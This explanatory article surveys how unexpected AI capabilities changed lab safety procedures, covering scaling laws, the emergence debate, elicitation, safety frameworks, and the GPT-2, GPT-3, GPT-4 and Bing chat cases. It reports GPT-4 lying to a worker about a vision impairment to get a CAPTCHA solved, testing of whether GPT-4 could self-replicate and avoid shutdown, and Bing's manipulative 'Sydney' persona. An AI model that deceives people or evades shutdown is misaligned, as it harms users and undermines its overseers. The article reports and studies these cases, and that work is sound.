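# How Capability Surprises Have Changed Safety Procedures at AI Labs

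## What counts as a capability surprise

A capability surprise occurs when an AI model turns out to do something that its developer had not expected or had not measured. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have met such surprises repeatedly since 2019. Their own staff found some before release, and the public found others afterwards. In many cases, the company then rewrote its rules for testing, releasing and reporting on models.

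Training a frontier model is expensive, and companies plan it carefully. They can forecast one measure of its success quite precisely, but they can learn little from that measure about any particular skill.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its loss is the average penalty on those predictions: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the penalty. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For parameters the curve is

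L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Researchers call a relation like this a scaling law. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), carried the trend for computing power two orders of magnitude further and reported at most a slight departure from it. A company can therefore estimate, before it spends the money, roughly what loss the money will buy.

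A lab can predict a model's loss from a scaling curve, but it can't tell from the curve what the model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) base an argument about safety on this gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Loss is an average over a vast range of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that range, so performance on the task can change abruptly while the average improves smoothly. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. They think the combination is a problem because predictable loss makes large models a safe investment, which speeds up their development, while the unpredictable skills make it hard to foresee the consequences of deploying them.

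Three-digit addition is their clearest example. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version was right 80% of the time. The larger of these two models has about 13.5 times as many parameters, and by the formula above its loss should be about 18% lower (1 − 13.5^−0.076). This figure is rough because the formula assumes that data is not the bottleneck. Someone tracking only the loss would have seen it continue its earlier trend and missed that the model had gone from getting nearly all the sums wrong to getting most of them right.

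The second part of the argument is probably more important for safety. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone types the input that reveals it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found prompts that got it to discuss anything, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game. Ganguli and colleagues also tested a use they oppose. They gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, wasn't built to predict recidivism, but it was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring algorithm. When the description included race, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

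Ganguli's team had the impression that skills depart abruptly from the smooth curve on a minority of tasks, but that such jumps are "not especially rare". Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) gave a firmer count in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance jumped, got worse with scale, was noisy, or showed no trend.

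### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their dozens of examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at full size. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design of comparable size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, which showed that scale alone was enough.

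Three Stanford researchers then argued that many of these jumps are artefacts of scoring. According to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the underlying skill often improves gradually and an all-or-nothing metric makes it look sudden. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the score counts only fully correct answers, then

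accuracy ≈ p^n

and a modest gain in p does strange things to the score:

| Chance of getting one step right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | about 0% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

On the hundred-step task, a model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy per step still scores close to zero. Gaining less than five more points per step then raises its score to 90%. The same calculation in reverse gives the accuracy per digit behind the addition results. If an answer has three digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. Accuracy per digit therefore rises fairly steadily over a thirtyfold increase in model size, which makes the improvement look much less sudden.

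Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under just two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing marks for multiple choice.

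The Stanford group wrote only that some earlier cases of emergence appear to be mirages, and left open that others are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two broad knowledge tests still has a tipping point under continuous metrics, once loss drops below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting point fell into separate clusters on an addition task, also under a continuous metric. If that holds for larger models, chance partly determines which skills a training run produces. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which performance jumps under continuous scoring, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

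A simpler objection to the Stanford analysis is that it gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, as Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Wei and colleagues had met the same problem two years earlier. On six emergent tasks, they saw loss improving in small models whose scores were still flat, but this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply. Some forecasts have since succeeded, including OpenAI's predictions of some GPT-4 results. Still, Lourie, Cho and colleagues write in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. They add that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even when those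 capabilities are hard to know in advance.

For safety purposes, an all-or-nothing metric is often the right one, because an attempt to break into a computer system that completes nine of ten steps still fails. Harm can therefore arrive suddenly even where the skill grew slowly. The Stanford result suggests that developers who score each step separately may see improvement before the final score changes. But this only works for tasks somebody has thought to test, so a better metric would not have revealed the ability that AI Dungeon players found.

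### Elicitation: how a finished model gains abilities

The arithmetic also explains why short tests can mislead about long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to give the length of task, H, that a model completes with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the number of steps rises to about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a short test. The formula simplifies by assuming a constant error rate and no self-correction. In the experiments, models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models trained to reason before answering did not.

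The other large source of surprise is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training or longer running time. It needs no bigger training run. For example, a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering (its chain of thought) can succeed where the same model fails if it answers at once. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, without such reasoning, could not execute even four steps of a simple running sum in one go, while R1, its reasoning version, executed more than 100.

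*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques of this sort, including web browsers and other tools, better prompts, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in stages. It compares them by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold increase, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which training after the main run drew out latent abilities, so that models built with similar compute differed widely in what they could do.

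Repeated attempts can also get a model to complete a task it usually fails, provided a program can check the results. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer that ran the test only once would most likely have recorded a failure.

A test score, then, is a lower bound on what a model can do, and it depends on the testers' tools, budget and effort. Developers know this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts seven of twelve published safety policies that include plans to elicit a model's full capabilities. It is hard to know how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation should match the resources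 of the attackers it worries about, and criticises the developer for never specifying those resources. Attackers can also keep trying long after testing ends, with tools that did not exist at the time.

### Kinds of surprise, and where they surface

A model can surprise its developer with an ability nobody expected, as with addition. It can also surprise them with a tendency, meaning something it does by default. Ganguli and colleagues found that their models produced steadily more toxic text as they grew larger, which no test of skill would have revealed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models makes the same distinction. Companies that sign it must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities.

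Another kind of surprise is a failure of measurement, where the model had the ability but the test missed it. Weak elicitation can cause this, and so can small samples. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. From outside, this can look exactly like a new ability, but it calls for a different response. An unexpected ability may need stronger safeguards and a bad tendency may need different training, while a faulty test casts doubt on every reassuring result it produced before.

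Where a surprise is discovered also matters, mostly because it affects what the developer can still do. Before release, the developer can delay, restrict or withhold the model. During internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, the release decision is still open, but the model may already have access to real code and networks. Once the public has found the behaviour, the developer can patch or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. At every stage there may be a detection lag, the time between a surprising behaviour and the developer's recognition of what it meant. This can happen even when the evidence is already in the company's logs.

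### Safety frameworks and their levels

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. Companies began publishing them in September 2023 and have revised them since. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. The three most prominent schemes, as METR recorded them in December 2025, use different vocabularies:

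- **Anthropic** pairs capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are increasingly strict sets of safeguards. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons crosses the threshold CBRN-3, which calls for ASL-3 safeguards. CBRN-4 concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.
- **OpenAI** rates a capability High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and requires safeguards before deployment. Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat without precedent, and requires safeguards even while the model is in development.
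- **Google DeepMind** sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

Google DeepMind derives its levels from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and the other two companies also start from dangers they have already described. Thresholds probably have to be written this way, but this approach leaves open what happens when a model does something nobody had listed.

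### Five questions for each case

The cases from GPT-2 onward differ a good deal in seriousness and in how much the companies disclosed. The same five questions can be put to all of them:

1. What did the developer expect, and had it written the expectation down before the surprise?
2. Who noticed: the developer's own testers, staff using the model, outside evaluators or the public?
3. How long did it take, counting from the behaviour itself to the moment the developer understood it?
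4. What changed afterwards in testing, release or reporting?
5. Did that change catch the next surprise, or did the next one come from somewhere else?

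## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4: staged release, restricted access and outside testing

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. With each model, it tried a new way of handling abilities it did not fully understand. Developers still use versions of all three methods in 2026.

### GPT-2: one model in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the company had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

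The most visible surprise was GPT-2's fluency. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) showed text from the model that stayed coherent for a page or more and matched the style of whatever opening it was given. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

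GPT-2 also had skills that nobody had trained it for. With a suitable prompt it answered questions about a passage, summarised articles and translated between languages. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. Most of its other untrained skills were weak. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. OpenAI still called the results surprising. It explained that these tasks are all part of predicting text in general, so a model that gets better at prediction should get better at them too. In 2019 the company wrote that it therefore expected further gains from more data and computing power, but it did not predict which skills would come next.

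OpenAI then withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, which was unusual in the field. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released only a version about 8% of the full size. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might lead to.

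In May the company turned this improvised decision into a procedure it called staged release, in which it would release a family of models gradually so that people could study each one before the next came out. It gave selected partners early access to the larger versions. By November all four sizes were public.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
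|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of four partner institutions. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise writing from versions of GPT-2 trained further on a specialised subject.

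The partners found grounds for concern. OpenAI reported in August that, in an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury group showed that GPT-2 could be trained further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

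Machine-generated text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that one text in a hundred was synthetic. Among 10,000 texts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged texts would be synthetic. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

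OpenAI released the full model anyway. In its November announcement, it gave two main reasons: it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because the last release raised the credibility score by 0.19 points but the last two together raised it by 0.84. A developer that compares each release only with the one before it can make many small increases without ever assessing their combined size.

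Staged release also works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Leaks can also end a staged release early. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights (the model's parameters) leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

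The method also missed programming, which mattered a year later. The partners' four projects covered persuasion, extremism, bias and detection, all of which followed from the dangers OpenAI had listed in February. Yet by July 2019 outside developers had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed computer code, and OpenAI listed it in its August timeline.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. OpenAI's handling of the press made this easier to believe. It had given a few journalists access to the full model before publication, and EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse"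 followed. One language researcher, in a post that The Next Web reproduced, objected that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

Others objected to the policy itself. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on defences more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little in this case but might set a useful precedent.

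That was close to OpenAI's own defence. Jack Clark, its policy director, argued that the field would one day have to handle much more dangerous research and had no precedents to learn from, so it had to create some. People in AI policy were mostly sympathetic. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they welcomed an attempt to develop publication norms even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

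The argument over GPT-2 resumed in March 2025, when OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from an old belief that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said none of the caution rested on such a belief. He also feared that, under the new account, staff would have to prove that a danger was imminent before anyone acted on it.

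The critics were probably right about the immediate danger, since nine months of monitoring found no strong evidence of misuse. But that doesn't show that caution was a mistake. In February 2019 nobody knew what people would do with the model, and it is still impossible to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in full then. The delay also did fairly little harm. Clark's argument has held up in one respect, because when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, commentators could compare the decision with GPT-2's staged release.

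Few developers now hold back the larger sizes of a model as OpenAI did in 2019. Developers that release in stages more often give one model to larger and larger groups of users.

### GPT-3: skills from a handful of examples

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown some ability to pick up a task from its prompt, known as in-context learning, and this time the developers suspected in advance that the ability would grow strongly with scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports their test of this hypothesis.

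Researchers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters through further training on thousands of examples. OpenAI tested GPT-3 without changing its parameters. The testers put a description of the task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had the model continue the pattern. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, GPT-3 scored 85 out of 100, up from GPT-2's 55. Adding examples also often improved larger models' scores more than smaller models'.

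Some consequences of the general trend surprised OpenAI, though the trend itself did not. In-context learning makes it very easy to give a model a new ability. The Middlebury researchers had needed GPT-2's weights and a round of training to produce their propaganda model. With GPT-3, any layperson could supply the examples in about five minutes, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told The New York Times in *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020).

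Code-writing was the best-known case. Jordan Singer, a product designer, gave GPT-3 a few plain-English descriptions of smartphone apps, each with matching code for the design tool Figma. The model then wrote such code for new descriptions, and it usually worked after one or two small corrections. Another early user, Sharif Shameem, got web-page layouts from requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* reports that the programmer John Carmack called the discovery "almost accidental" and said it gave him a slight shiver.

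Accounts differ on who noticed first. The New York Times reported that the behaviour surprised even GPT-3's creators. A year later, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers wrote that their early investigation had shown that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions in Python, a common programming language. Both accounts may be true, because staff could have known about the simple programs without realising that a designer could use the model to produce a nearly working app.

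The same paper introduced HumanEval, a set of short Python problems in which an answer counts as correct only if the program works. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8%. If OpenAI had relied on HumanEval in 2020, it would have recorded a zero for a skill that early users were already demonstrating and that OpenAI soon turned into a product with further training.

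### Access through an interface

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped publishing its main models' weights. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the company's servers and receive its reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would pay for research, and few outsiders could afford to run such a large model themselves. Third, the company could not predict how people would use the model, so it felt safer to start with a few users and be able to cut them off. This was a direct response to the problem with GPT-2, because OpenAI could not withdraw a version of that model once it was public.

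Access began as a private test. Before a customer's application could launch, OpenAI reviewed what it did, who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer would handle misuse. Reviewers were most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Players of AI Dungeon showed that an application can be more open-ended than it appears.

Restricted access also limits outside scrutiny. By September 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's programme for academic researchers, and the company was admitting very few. With GPT-2, anyone could eventually download the model and look for problems.

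### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found

In March 2022, OpenAI reviewed nearly two years of this arrangement in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a rare case of a developer comparing its own predictions with what happened.

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It also worried about misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, and built its rules and detection systems around these dangers. By 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some sent spam advertising dubious medical products. Others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to foresee some of these uses, and had foreseen others without expecting them to be so common. It was also slower to act where it had no clear policy.

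OpenAI capped the length of text that customers could generate because past influence operations had paid people to write long misleading articles. A trial with longer outputs then showed that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can amplify misleading content that already exists.

OpenAI also admitted in the review that it first saw GPT-3 as an internal research project and did less than it might have to filter toxic text out of the training data. Users noticed the result soon after access opened. Jerome Pesenti, who led Facebook's AI lab, publicly called GPT-3 "unsafe" because of the sexist and racist text it produced. OpenAI found that existing academic tests often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice, so it built its own measures of toxicity. It also built software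 for detecting banned content, and used both to clean up later training data.

The review is fairly solid evidence that unexpected abuse was common, because OpenAI found it with systems built to look for something else. It is much weaker evidence that the influence operations OpenAI feared were rare. OpenAI could count only the people it caught, and competent propagandists try harder to avoid detection than spammers who send thousands of similar messages. It also published no breakdown of the cases. At least one experiment suggested that GPT-3 could be used for influence operations. In July 2020 a student, Liam Porr, posted several blog articles written with GPT-3, which drew 26,000 readers, and only a few of them suspected a machine.

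Fear of mass manipulation and disinformation was among OpenAI's main reasons for withholding GPT-2, but the company later gave these risks less priority. Its first safety framework, from the end of 2023, included persuasion among the dangers to test for. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

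The company's broader lesson from GPT-3 was to release a system, watch how people use it, and improve the safeguards for the next one. It came to call this approach iterative deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out a weakness to Nolan. The approach works best when a developer releases models often and changes little between them, because then experience with one model is a good guide to the next. It offers less protection when a new model differs greatly from the last one, which is when a capability surprise seems most likely. It also always depends on someone using a model in an unexpected way before the developer can improve the safeguards in response.

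Restricted access has lasted longer as a practice than the staged release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI published progressively larger versions of the model. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their strongest models on servers they control.

### GPT-4: outside experts before release

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of the intervening time testing the model, with help from people outside the company. It may have done this because, as the 2022 review reported, its own list of dangers had proved incomplete and standard tests had not filled the gaps.

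OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with a system card, a long account of the model's risks and the steps the company had taken to reduce them. It had published a simpler version of this for GPT-2, a short model card describing that model's limits and biases. More than 50 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security red-teamed GPT-4, which means they deliberately tried to make it fail or do harm. OpenAI used their findings to adjust the model and its safeguards.

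The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own, a question that had hardly arisen with GPT-2. It checked whether the model could copy itself to new computers, acquire money or other resources, and avoid being shut down. The testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then gave it parts of the problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server or hiring a person online for a small job. In one exercise, with researchers' help, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, the testers found GPT-4 ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself.

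The tests gave useful evidence, but only a lower bound on what the model could do. The testers could not fine-tune the model for these tasks, and they worked with earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. The released version was better at some of the things that had limited the earlier ones.

The testers' independence was also limited, because OpenAI chose them and decided what they could see. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, because outside auditors might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access to the next one. OpenAI told the public less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. It gave no details of GPT-4's size, architecture, training data or computing power, citing competition as well as safety.

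As of 2026, system cards and some outside testing are routine at the leading companies. The question of whether models can act autonomously also remains, and it shaped the first safety frameworks, which appeared within months of GPT-4's release.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Alongside the testing, OpenAI tried to forecast the model's performance before training had finished. It began with the loss and fitted this curve to much smaller models:

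L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company made its forecast, which proved very accurate, shortly after the main run began and without looking at partial results.

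A forecast of coding ability was more ambitious. For HumanEval, OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used the relation

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. A problem that a model solves half the time counts as 0.69 in the average, and one it solves 1% of the time counts as 4.6. As models improve, the average falls towards zero, and each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks it by the same proportion.

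OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of its other forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was an advance on 2019, when OpenAI could predict only that skills would generally improve. But the method cannot include a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This means the method can predict how a weak skill will grow, but not the emergence of a skill that small models don't show at all, which is the kind most likely to surprise a developer.

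On another task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did better. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a decline. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad decision even if it happens to win, because it loses $89 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. A model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome, and then fail when a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

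GPT-4's exam results were similarly uneven. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, it did no better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for either test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives a further reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Whether a model picks the right option depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict how all of these probabilities change with scale.

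OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. Such a record would show which of the listed abilities were surprises.

Forecasts and expert testing could not show how GPT-4 would behave with millions of users. In February 2023, before OpenAI officially released GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on the model, alarmed users with its behavior. Later, hackers working for several governments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI and Microsoft detected the hackers and cut off their access. OpenAI (2024) pointed out that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

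## Bing chat and GPT-4o: behaviour that users found after release

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Both companies had tested their models first, but users found disturbing behaviour within days. These surprises concerned the models' tendencies more than their capabilities. The developers knew that a language model could write a declaration of love or a compliment, but they had not expected theirs to do it so readily or go so far.

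Both companies still changed how they release models. Bad tendencies can affect anyone who uses the product, whereas a dangerous skill usually causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it. Existing tests were also poorly suited to finding such tendencies, because they mostly measured skill or resistance to misuse.

### Bing chat in long conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of its GPT-4-based chatbot to a limited group of users after what looked like thorough testing. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft staff began red-teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022. Before the preview, a team of specialists also red-teamed the chatbot itself over many rounds, largely to learn how hostile users might exploit it.

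The users who caused the alarm about Bing chat were mostly just talking to it. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, had a long conversation in which the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It also complained of being stuck in a chatbox, according to Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023). Another technology writer, Ben Thompson, talked to it for two hours and called the conversation the most surprising computer experience of his life.

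Microsoft responded on 15 February in the first of several posts titled *The new Bing & Edge* (2023). It had found that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested this was because a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment and for exploring the world in general.

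In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI-written answers were positive. That figure could easily hide the problem, because only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users asked for longer chats, and four days later the company raised the limits to 6 and 60. It raised them to 15 and 150 in mid-March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023), and to 20 and 200 soon afterwards. On 1 June it raised them to 30 and 300, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

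The limit on conversation length was a good emergency measure because it worked immediately and did not require Microsoft to fully understand the cause. But it only kept users from encountering the behaviour. In April Microsoft still listed the limit as the remedy for what it now called "conversational drift", and was evaluating other remedies. By June users could again have conversations twice as long as those in which the behaviour had first appeared. Microsoft had been changing the system daily, so the longer chats may well have been safer by then.

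### Could Microsoft have known?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is only partly convincing, because a tester can type 15 questions as easily as a columnist can. But Microsoft had no reason to think that many people would want to have such long conversations.

Microsoft may have had an early warning. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, described a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and said that nobody would believe any report of its behaviour. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Mollman could not verify the replies, but they resemble what Roose saw. If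 they are genuine, the detection lag was about twelve weeks, and the Microsoft representative who answered the complaint apparently did not recognise the problem.

OpenAI may have advised Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* attributes this claim to the Wall Street Journal.

Microsoft came to treat the limited preview as testing, meant to reveal uses that its staff had not imagined. By April it was also measuring harm in simulated conversations. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program simulated the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. This let Microsoft check far more multi-turn conversations than people could read, but only for problems that the experts had thought to include.

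### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

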